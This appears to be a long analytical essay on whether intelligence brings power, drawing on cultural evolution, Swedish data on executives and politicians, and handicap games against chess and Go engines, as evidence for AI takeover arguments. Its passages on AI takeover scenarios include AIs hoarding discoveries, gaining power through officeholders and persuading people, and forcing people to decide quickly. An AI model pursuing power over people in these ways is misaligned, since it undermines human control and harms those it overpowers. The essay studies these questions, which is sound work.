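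The timing supports her. The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and their brains were already as large as ours. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for about 96 percent of that time nobody farmed or lived in cities. The delay is a bit less striking than it sounds. Brain shape kept changing until somewhere between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which may or may not have affected how people thought. Humans were also formidable well before they farmed. They had already reached every continent except Antarctica, and most of the largest animals of Australia and the Americas had died out, probably in part because people hunted them. Even so, people with modern brains were fairly unimportant animals for a very long time.

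The lag shows that a human brain doesn't bring power quickly by itself. It is weaker evidence against brains being the root cause, because compounding growth looks flat for a long time before it rises steeply.

### Clever people without the right knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done the most to bring this view to general readers, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarize his thesis as saying that humans are not especially smart as individuals. He argues that our "collective brains" produced our technology, which people often use without knowing why it works.

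His best-known evidence comes from stranded European explorers. In 1845 John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two well-supplied ships and 129 officers and crew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition*. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died. Inuit families had lived in the region for generations on seals, fish and caribou. According to Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments*, Inuit later told the explorer John Rae that about forty survivors had come past hauling sledges and a boat, bought some seal meat and moved on. Inuit found 35 bodies later that winter, and the state of many pointed to cannibalism. Half a century later Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, learned from the local people how to dress in furs and drive dogs, and sailed away safely.

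Henrich also cites Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there ate a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills gathered and ate it too, but apparently without the full local preparation, which removes most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They wasted away even though their stomachs were full. Their companion John King moved in with the Yandruwandha and survived.

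Henrich hand-picked these failures, much as Kokotajlo hand-picked successful conquests. Even local skills might not have saved Franklin's men, because more than a hundred of them landed at once where Inuit lived in small, mobile groups. But Henrich doesn't need a success rate, because he only has to show that capable adults can starve where others live well, and that the difference lies in what each group has learned.

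Some of this knowledge is hard to reason out even in principle. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, but nobody can taste them, so a clever cook who cut the process short would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. Without a chemical test, a cook who follows tradition does better than one who relies on her own reasoning.

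### What happened in Tasmania

If power comes from a shared stock of skills, a group cut off from others might lose some of those skills. Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to fifteen, and bone tools vanished soon afterward.

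Henrich explained the loss with a model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and most fall short. A few do better than their teacher, through luck or experiment, and they become the teachers of the next generation. The average skill, *z*, then changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how widely the results vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that someone surpasses the teacher. If α is eight times β, a skill improves only in a group of more than about 1,700 and decays in a smaller one. If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 600. A drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would make the harder skill, with the eightfold ratio, decay while the easier one kept improving. This roughly matches Henrich's account of Tasmania,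 where stone tools got slightly better as bone tools disappeared.

He also compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, to rule out climate as the cause. The Fuegians lived in a colder place and hunted similar animals, but there were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. They had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools.

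Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute nearly all of this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making things that took more skill, including baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the most skilled person, since children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Only two of eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as a risky environment, found that bigger populations had more complex technology.

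In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that the model still works if people learn mostly from their parents, so long as they sometimes copy someone better. That follows from the mathematics, and Vaesen himself had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model "largely withstands" more cautious assumptions. Henrich and colleagues also objected that most of the negative studies counted the members of a group when they should have counted everyone the group learned from. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures those contacts.

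Laboratory results are mixed. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people build virtual objects on a computer and found that groups made more complex ones than any isolated person could in the same time. Large, partly connected groups did best, though individual reasoning produced many of the innovations. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people folded paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when each person saw a single predecessor's work, perhaps because more examples were too much to remember.

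The Tasmanian case is too disputed to be strong evidence. But the dispute is mostly about whether the number of learners determines the pace of progress, and neither side doubts that people depend on skills passed down from earlier generations. The explorers and everyday life are better evidence of that dependence.

### Toddlers against apes

One experiment bears directly on what humans have that apes lack. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and to 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took three to five hours of tests over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as the experimenter moved it or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

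| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after seeing it | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap was in learning a solution by watching someone else, the skill cumulative culture most depends on. Tomasello and Moll (2010) say the result doesn't fit the idea that humans simply have more "cerebral horsepower". Tomasello also worked on the experiment.

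The tie is partly by design, because the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so the tie doesn't mean that adult humans reason about objects no better than apes. The comparison is still informative, because if humans just had more of one general ability, children who matched chimpanzees on physical tasks should also have matched them on social tasks.

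Two other doubts are harder to dismiss. A human ran every test, so only the children were learning from their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that this mattered. They also concede that children did better on the physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as where a noise came from. Other people's intentions are also hidden causes, so the human specialty might be a more general kind of reasoning that makes people good at understanding each other. That would fit Yudkowsky's side of the argument better.

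### Culture needs a brain that can absorb it

The toddler results count against a simple version of the species analogy, but they also support its defenders' best reply. Learning from others is a cognitive ability, and humans are far better at it than chimpanzees. Humans became powerful through culture, and a difference in minds explains why chimpanzees didn't have that kind of culture. Grace's example of Alice and Bob can't count against this, because both are human and their brains hardly differ, even though their cultures differ enormously.

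One small experiment made the opposite comparison. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took an infant chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and for nine months raised her as much as possible like their baby son. Gua was ahead of the boy on many tests at first, but she never learned to talk. She had access to the same culture as the boy but could take in only a little of it.

It is unclear how much of the difference is inborn. Clarke and Heyes wonder why Henrich, who credits culture with so much, treats the skills of cultural learning as genetic. Children might learn some of those skills from the people around them, as they learn a language. If so, the inborn gap between humans and chimpanzees is smaller than the toddlers' scores suggest, because the toddlers had already spent two and a half years among people. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius,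 2022) argues that accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to forager life, in which camps mixed and exchanged members. On either account, better learning and richer social life probably reinforced each other.

A modest cognitive difference may therefore have had an enormous effect because it let knowledge start to accumulate. No one knows whether another such threshold lies above us. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so no AI could stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and AIs could differ from us only in speed. Another reader thought speed might be enough. He imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. That seems to me a good description of how someone would fall behind, though he added that it applies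 only if the world is full of fast AIs.

People could also study and use much of what an AI discovers, as the Mapuche adopted horses from the Spanish, whereas gorillas can learn almost nothing from human science. This would help less if the AI's discoveries were too hard to understand or came too fast, or if the AI kept them secret.

### What an AI inherits

Grace doesn't expect AI to have to start from nothing, although her comparison of AI with Alice assumes it does. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of Bob's inheritance. Her best guess is that they will be better than people both at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating, which would put them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that AI also depends on this inheritance, since someone who magically had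 the code and computers to train a language model in 1950 might not have got it to do much without an internet to learn from.

An AI with this inheritance is better placed than Franklin was. It has read about Inuit clothing, and it knows why manioc needs soaking. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train and then dies, and people pass on what they learn far less exactly than copies of an AI can. In Henrich's model, such exact copying would shrink α, the loss in copying, almost to nothing. But perfect copying also removes the variation that drives improvement in the model, so the copies would need to try different things and find out which worked.

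Two parts of the objection still hold. One is that some know-how has never been written down. People pick up habits by working beside each other, and Grace points out that a factory contains the ideas of those who built it, even if its owner couldn't explain them. An AI could probably learn much of this by watching, asking and experimenting, but it would need access to workshops and people, and some experiments would take time.

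Limited access to society's technology is the more serious obstacle to an AI gaining power. Bob can use that technology because he has a job, a bank account and legal rights. An AI has only what its owners and the law allow, and its owners normally keep any money it earns. Grace also expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual work, which would add to the knowledge everyone shares. Limited access does protect people, but only while they keep withholding things like bank accounts and laboratories. Owners have a reason to provide both if they make an AI more useful.

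### One mind or many

The species analogy gives little support to the idea that a single mind could overpower everyone. No human ever dominated the other animals alone, and a lone human without inherited tools is easy prey for a leopard. Grace makes the same point about technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, who was famous for his brilliance. She argues that people who expect one somewhat superhuman AI to produce better weapons than such a project are confusing what a human can do with what a human society can do. An AI vastly more intelligent than von Neumann might be different, but the history of species gives no evidence of what a lone mind of that kind could achieve.

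The analogy is more worrying for a population of AIs. Humans learned from one another much better than their relatives did and ended up controlling those relatives' fate, and large numbers of AIs that shared discoveries might have a similar advantage over people. The closest precedent may be the Neanderthals, who had brains as large as ours and a culture of their own. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our species spreading through Europe. The two groups interbred, and researchers still argue about whether our species was cleverer, more numerous, better connected or just luckier with the climate. Still, the Neanderthals' culture did not save them from a population that may have had only a slight advantage.

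The analogy between early humans and AIs holds only if the AIs could come to keep their discoveries, and the means of using them, for themselves. Early humans had no obligations to the apes and did not share what they learned with them, whereas a population of AIs would start with owners and customers who had first claim on what it learned.

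## Whether the most intelligent people hold the most power

Comparing people with each other avoids one weakness of the species analogy. Two adults in the same country share most of their culture, tools and institutions, so if the more intelligent one tends to gain more power, better inherited technology can't be the reason. If intelligence reliably brought power, the most intelligent people would presumably hold the most of it.

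The most intelligent people do not hold the most power, as Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power has even less to do with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's drives and skills. But developers currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at these tasks has much to do with gaining power.

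Patel thinks people overrate scheming because games such as Go and Diplomacy reward it. The philosopher Stephen Cave traces the link between intelligence and rule much further back in *Intelligence: a history* (2017), an essay for the magazine Aeon. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and Aristotle thought that people who reason well are the natural masters of those who don't. Europeans later cited the supposed stupidity of other peoples to justify colonizing them, and in the twentieth century American states sterilized people officials had labeled feeble-minded. Cave suggests that people brought up to believe the cleverest should rule will expect cleverer machines to rule them. This may explain why people readily fear being ruled by machines, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Most of the rulers in this history also already had power and claimed superior intelligence to justify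 it.

Grace made a more systematic case in 2022. She agrees that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. The argument for AI takeover depends on a lead in intelligence eventually outweighing a deficit in all of these, and she knows of no reason to believe it would. People with an IQ of 130, about the top 2 percent, apparently earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become famous through cleverness, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it. Scientists and engineers use theirs to make decisions about the world, and fewer of them get very rich. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people to gain at least as much from using it as from displaying it.

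### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden has unusually good data on this because for decades its army tested the intelligence of almost every young man, usually at 18. Hardly any of them had power at that age, so later success can't have affected their scores.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the test scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with their later careers. About 26,000 of the men ran a company between 2004 and 2010, and 148 ran one with assets of more than about $1.3 billion. The chief executives of these large companies scored on average about one standard deviation above other men in cognitive ability, which is 15 points on an IQ scale. The median one scored higher than 83 percent of men, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5 percent. Doctors scored higher than these chief executives.

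The chief executives stood out more for noncognitive ability, a psychologist's rating of qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. The median head of a large company scored higher than 92 percent of men on this rating. It had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who would run a company of any size. Height also helped predict this, with a centimeter worth about as much as one IQ point. Still, Patel's guess about height is wrong for this group, since the heads of large companies exceeded other men by about two-thirds of a standard deviation in height and a full standard deviation in cognitive ability.

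Even together, the three traits explained little about who got to the top. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of these traits than the median head of a large company, and about 18,000 of them worked in corporate management. The traits explained only about 9 percent of the variation in pay among chief executives. But the data showed no level at which extra intelligence stopped helping. Pay rose in a nearly straight line with test scores, even within the top 4 percent.

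Founders are perhaps the most relevant group for AI, because nobody promoted them. Those who ran family firms they had started scored only about a third of a standard deviation above the average man in cognitive ability. They also scored somewhat below chief executives of firms without family control, even after the researchers adjusted for company size. Most of these firms were small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the founders of giant companies. Still, it suggests that boards and recruiters select for test-taking ability more strongly than business success does.

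*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same army tests to study Swedish politicians. Over six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the male population in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. These averages are higher than Grace's description of a "slightly shifted curve" suggests, since a score 0.84 standard deviations above average is higher than about 80 percent of men's. But the scores don't follow power closely, because mayors scored lower than members of parliament even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

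The table gives average scores on the army's nine-point scale for people in several occupations in 2011. Two points are roughly one standard deviation.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Men in general | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councilors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
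| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The results strongly support Patel's view. The economists outscored all three groups of politicians on the cognitive test, but the mayors and members of parliament had higher leadership scores than the economists. However, the army's psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before interviewing him for the leadership score, so the leadership scores may partly measure cognitive ability.

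Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with their own siblings, who started out with much the same money and connections. The gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. This is relevant to Grace's doubt about whether intelligence wins out over time, because it shows that among people who start with similar resources, the more intelligent tend to get further. But getting ahead of people with similar resources is easier than overcoming a disadvantage in everything else.

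### Whether ability levels off at the top

Income is only a rough guide to power, since a successful surgeon may earn more than a cabinet minister. But researchers can measure income for everybody, and they disagree about how intelligence relates to it among the highest earners.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's cognitive ability test. Ability rose with wages over most of the wage range, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In announcing the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) attributed this largely to luck and social background.

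The result may be specific to Sweden or to how the researchers measured pay. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) made the same comparison with Finnish conscripts and found nearly the same curve for the lower nine-tenths of earners, but above that, ability kept rising to the very top, and faster. Of the top 1 percent of earners, 29 percent had the highest possible test score. Terviö could not explain the difference from Sweden. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the Finnish pattern in Norway too, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country.

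The disagreement matters less for the question of power than it seems, because both sides found similar ability at the top. The top 1 percent of earners in Finland and Norway scored about one standard deviation above men with middling incomes, and ability in Sweden plateaued at a similar level. Bratsberg and colleagues also found that some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, which seems very unlikely given these figures. People seem to almost always need a certain amount of intelligence to reach a powerful position, but having a great deal of it is far from enough to get them there.

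### What a weak correlation means

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. This rose to 0.27 after they corrected for the narrow range of ability in many samples, such as those of managers who had already passed a selection process. They concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than people had thought. It was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions instead of a written test. Either looking clever helps more than being clever, as Grace's remark about writers and comedians would suggest, or people assume that their leaders must be clever.

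A correlation of 1 would mean that intelligence predicted leadership perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help predict it at all. Squaring the correlation of 0.27 shows that intelligence is associated with about 7 percent of the variation in leadership. A person one standard deviation above average in intelligence would on average be 0.27 standard deviations above average as a leader. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the better leader about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if intelligence made no difference.

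The link between intelligence and power is weak for predicting individuals, but it can have large effects at the extremes. Adams and colleagues found that a quarter of the heads of large companies came from the top 7.5 percent of men in cognitive ability, and only a twentieth came from the bottom 46 percent. A man in the top group was thus about 30 times as likely to run a large company as a man in the bottom group. This ratio is rough because only about seven of the 148 heads came from the bottom group, and some of the difference must come from schooling and family. Even in the top group, only about one man in 2,600 got such a job. The average lead in ability that the researchers measured is about what a correlation of around 0.27 between cognitive ability and whatever gets a man to the top of a large company would produce.

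The same arithmetic weakens Patel's opening observation. If the correlation between power and intelligence is 0.27, the most powerful one in a million people would have an average IQ of about 120. With a correlation of 0.5, which would make intelligence a very important cause of power, their average would still be only about 137, and several thousand people in every million would be more intelligent than that. So we should expect physicists to have higher IQs than presidents even if intelligence matters a great deal. The measured correlations are much better evidence for Patel's view than the fact that Trump is not a great scientist.

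### Beyond the human range

Defenders of the takeover argument can accept all these findings and still consider them irrelevant. They argue that people differ only a little in intelligence, so other advantages decide who gains power, but that a superintelligence would differ from us much more than we differ from one another. One reader suggested to Patel that a better comparison might be between humans and lions.

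Grace anticipated this reply and denied that human differences are small, using chess as her example. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Relying on guesses from an internet forum, she estimated that random moves and amateur play are between 400 and 2,800 points apart. On these figures, the human range is about as wide as much of the range below it. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at the level of the world champion until 1997, which also suggests that the human range is wide.

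This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the village idiot and Einstein are practically equal in intelligence. It is incomplete as an answer about superintelligence, because the gap between the worst and best humans doesn't show how far an AI might surpass the best. Chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they may exaggerate how much people differ in general ability. Grace's point still poses a problem for anyone who expects an AI slightly above the top of the human range to become unstoppable. If the range is wide, and crossing most of it brings only a modest gain in power, they have to explain why the effect of intelligence would suddenly get so much larger.

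A wide enough gap in intelligence could have a big effect even if each further gain helped no more than the last. If leadership kept improving by 0.27 standard deviations for every standard deviation of intelligence, an AI 20 standard deviations above the average person in intelligence would be 5.4 standard deviations above average as a leader, better than all but a few hundred people alive today. That is a large effect from such a weak correlation, but being one of the best few hundred leaders in the world is still far from being able to prevail over everyone else together.

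The number itself is unreliable. Intelligence tests rank people against other people, so a score of 20 standard deviations has no clear meaning, and the line might bend in either direction beyond the range where anyone has tested it. The Swedish scale gives the same top mark to the best 4 percent of men, so even for humans it can't show how the top one in a million fare. One commenter on Grace's essay thought that most very high earners probably have IQs above 130. That is wrong for the heads of large Swedish companies, only about a tenth of whom scored that high, but it is fair to worry that data are lacking at the levels of intelligence that matter most to the argument.

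The data also come from countries where parties nominate politicians and boards appoint executives. An AI trying to seize power would ignore those procedures. In a contest without rules, intelligence might matter more, or it might matter less than ruthlessness and already having an army.

### Social skill and numbers

Patel contrasts the physicist with the politician, but an AI might have the strengths of both. An EA Forum reply to Patel's essay describes a hypothetical AI with a great physicist's understanding of technology and Trump's feel for people, running as thousands of copies that work toward the same goals. According to the reply, a human leader usually lacks one of these two strengths, because a president has authority but may have little idea what physics and engineering would let him do with it.

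The Swedish results suggest that such a combination would be more useful than reasoning alone, since noncognitive ability was a better predictor than cognitive ability of who would run a company. They also give a reason for caution, because most of the 60,000 men with better combined traits than the typical head of a large company did not get to run one. There were plenty of good candidates, and only 148 men in the sample headed large companies. Copies of an AI would be less exposed to this kind of bad luck, because if one copy failed to win anyone's confidence, thousands of others could try elsewhere.

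Trust is harder to copy. Grace argues that AI systems would have a serious handicap as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. An employer might reasonably prefer a less able person or a simpler tool for any job in which betrayal would do serious harm. In the future she sketches, most AIs gain little power because they own no property, can't vote and are widely distrusted. The main danger in that future is that AIs are very persuasive and might convince people that they are an oppressed minority who deserve more. Experiments can partly answer how persuasive AI is. But an AI could also gain power through someone who already holds an office, as Kokotajlo's imagined advisers do, and then the authority Patel describes would work in its favor.

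Patel expects AI to become powerful through groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that people's IQs are only modestly linked to their incomes, while a nation's average IQ is strongly linked to how well the nation does. Intelligent people save more and cooperate better, and others benefit from what they invent. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. He therefore prefers the many-AIs version of the claim, in which automated firms outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways," to the single-AI version.

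Intelligence correlates more strongly with income across nations than across individuals partly because of averaging. Luck makes one person's income hard to predict, but it largely cancels out across millions of people, so national averages can correlate strongly even if each person's intelligence has only a small effect. Jones has a better argument, that a one-point difference in IQ goes with a much larger difference in income between countries than between individuals in the same country. But some of this is because rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores. Groups probably gain more from ability than their members do individually, but how much more is uncertain.

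The distinction between outcompeting people and outthinking them is also less sharp than Patel makes it. One of his readers pointed out that Amazon beats its rivals partly by thinking hard, as an organization, about where to put warehouses and what to stock. A firm made up of AIs would do the same with better thinkers. In Patel's version, the firm would also start with customers, a bank account and legal protection, advantages that Grace says a lone AI would lack.

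His two main claims are also in tension. Leaders need authority and trust because people do the work and the fighting, and people can refuse. As automated firms take over more of that work, fewer people could stop anything by refusing.

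## How much material a stronger player can give away

Board games come closer than careers to showing how much intelligence makes up for a lack of money, allies or office. Two people never differ in only one of these, so their careers can't isolate the effect of intelligence. In chess, a strong player can give "odds" by starting without a knight or a rook, and the results show roughly how much skill the missing piece was worth. Computers now play chess and Go far better than any person, so the same experiment can test a wider gap in skill than any between two people, though only at one task.

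### Ratings and a worked handicap

The Elo scale, which Grace used to compare the best and worst chess players, turns results into numbers. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 50 percent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. International masters are typically rated around 2,400, grandmasters 2,500 or more, and the world's best a little above 2,800.

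Suppose an engine is 1,200 rating points stronger than its opponent. With equal material, its expected score is 99.9 percent. If it gives up enough material to lower its effective rating by 900 points, it keeps a 300-point lead, a quarter of its original advantage. Since 10^(−300/400) is about 0.18, its expected score is then 1/1.18, or about 85 percent. Another 300 points of handicap would make the match even, and 300 more would cut its expected score to 15 percent.

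The number of rating points a handicap is worth depends on how strong the players are, which this subtraction ignores. Beginners leave pieces undefended every few moves, so an extra knight makes little difference in their games. A grandmaster who lost a knight for nothing against another grandmaster would normally resign. The 900-point figure therefore has to come from actual games.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

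Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Since 2024, its volunteers have used the free site Lichess to run versions that start with pieces missing. By December 2025, these versions had played more than a million games.

In the spring of 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players, played Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, added that other players in the world's top 50 had done much worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games without a win.

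Nakamura then played Leela with a larger handicap, a rook, and lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), he had expected the rook to make more of a difference. He also drew a match with a queen as the handicap, in even faster games.

A later challenge offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over thirty games when Leela gave up its queen for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86 percent against strong players in the first 300 games, which mostly allowed three minutes and no extra time. The organizers then added a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

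| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura, 16 games | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura, 14 games | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the top 50, 59 games | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec a move | 75% |
| Rook | Club players and masters, 31 games | 90 min + 30 sec a move | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong, 34 games | 3 min + 1 sec a move | 41% |

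The slow games took place in November 2025, when a club in Jerusalem fielded players with an average rating of 2,166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for Leela, 8 draws and 5 losses at rook odds. Under the Elo formula, that 71 percent score means Leela played about 155 points above its opponents' average, or at about 2,321, without a rook. Many of the players were teenagers, whose ratings often lag behind their strength, so the true figure may be higher. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by a stronger engine, and some players lost despite accuracy above 90 percent.

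In fast games, a queen is about the limit of what Leela can give away and still beat most people. The Jerusalem report says a player needs to be close to international master strength just to break even at queen odds in blitz. One enthusiast on a chess forum reported winning around 20 percent of about 1,400 games against the bot. But even an amateur can win with enough extra material. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that graphs thousands of such games, had played about fifteen normal games of chess in his life. He described losing repeatedly at queen odds, then winning within nine games when Leela played without its bishops and knights, mainly by trading pieces whenever he could.

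### Why the price of a piece varies

Time to think seems to have been worth far more to Leela's human opponents than the difference between a knight and a rook. Leela performed at about 2,909 at rook odds against top grandmasters in blitz, nearly 600 points better than in Jerusalem. In a game of sixty moves, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the Jerusalem players two hours. The two groups were very different, so the comparison is rough. Still, by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, an evenly matched opponent in slow chess would be rated about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds, a difference of only 200 points. If anything similar is true outside chess, an AI short of resources would do best by forcing people to decide quickly.

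In Jerusalem, Leela performed better against titled players than against the field as a whole. When Leela is behind, it often lets its opponent force a draw by repeating moves. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on for a win and sometimes lost.

How much material an engine can give away also depends on its training. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well. When it is a piece down, every move loses against good replies, so it picks the one that would hold out longest and loses slowly in a simple game. The volunteers therefore trained special networks on games in which Leela played a piece down against other networks that imitate human players. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Leela learned which positions people misplay, and it steers toward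 them.

Two matches at knight odds show the effect of this training. In March 2024 David Navara beat a version without it, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, faced a trained version and won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By the Elo formula, Leela performed about 150 points below its opponent in the first match and about 130 above in the second. The matches were short and the mix of time limits differed, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. A third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, lost fourteen of eighteen games with fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

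More calculation can make Leela worse at odds games. Kaufman explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that when the engine searches deeper, it rates every move as hopeless and stops setting traps that a human would probably miss. At the time, the team limited it to 800 positions a move when it started without its queen and 20,000 when it started without a knight. After Joel Benjamin did well on the first day of a slow match at knight odds, they raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000, because he had time to see more than the opponent Leela was designed to face. Leela won the rest of the match by one game, which Kaufman admits may have been luck.

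So a good part of the apparent raw skill in these results is knowledge of how people make mistakes. That is worrying in one respect, because a language model is trained on more writing about human mistakes than any chess engine is. But Leela learned this from an enormous number of practice games under the exact rules of the contest, and an AI planning to take power would have nothing comparable.

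### Go professionals with two extra stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Two stones are worth about 18 points, which is a lot between professionals, whose games are often decided by a few points.

In *Go Lives*, Frank Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who estimates that the program FineArt wins about 90 percent of its online games against professionals when it gives them a two-stone handicap and each side takes about a minute a move. There is less evidence for three stones. A forum thread, *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*, mentions a professional who lost every game in a series against the program KataGo, playing mostly with three stones.

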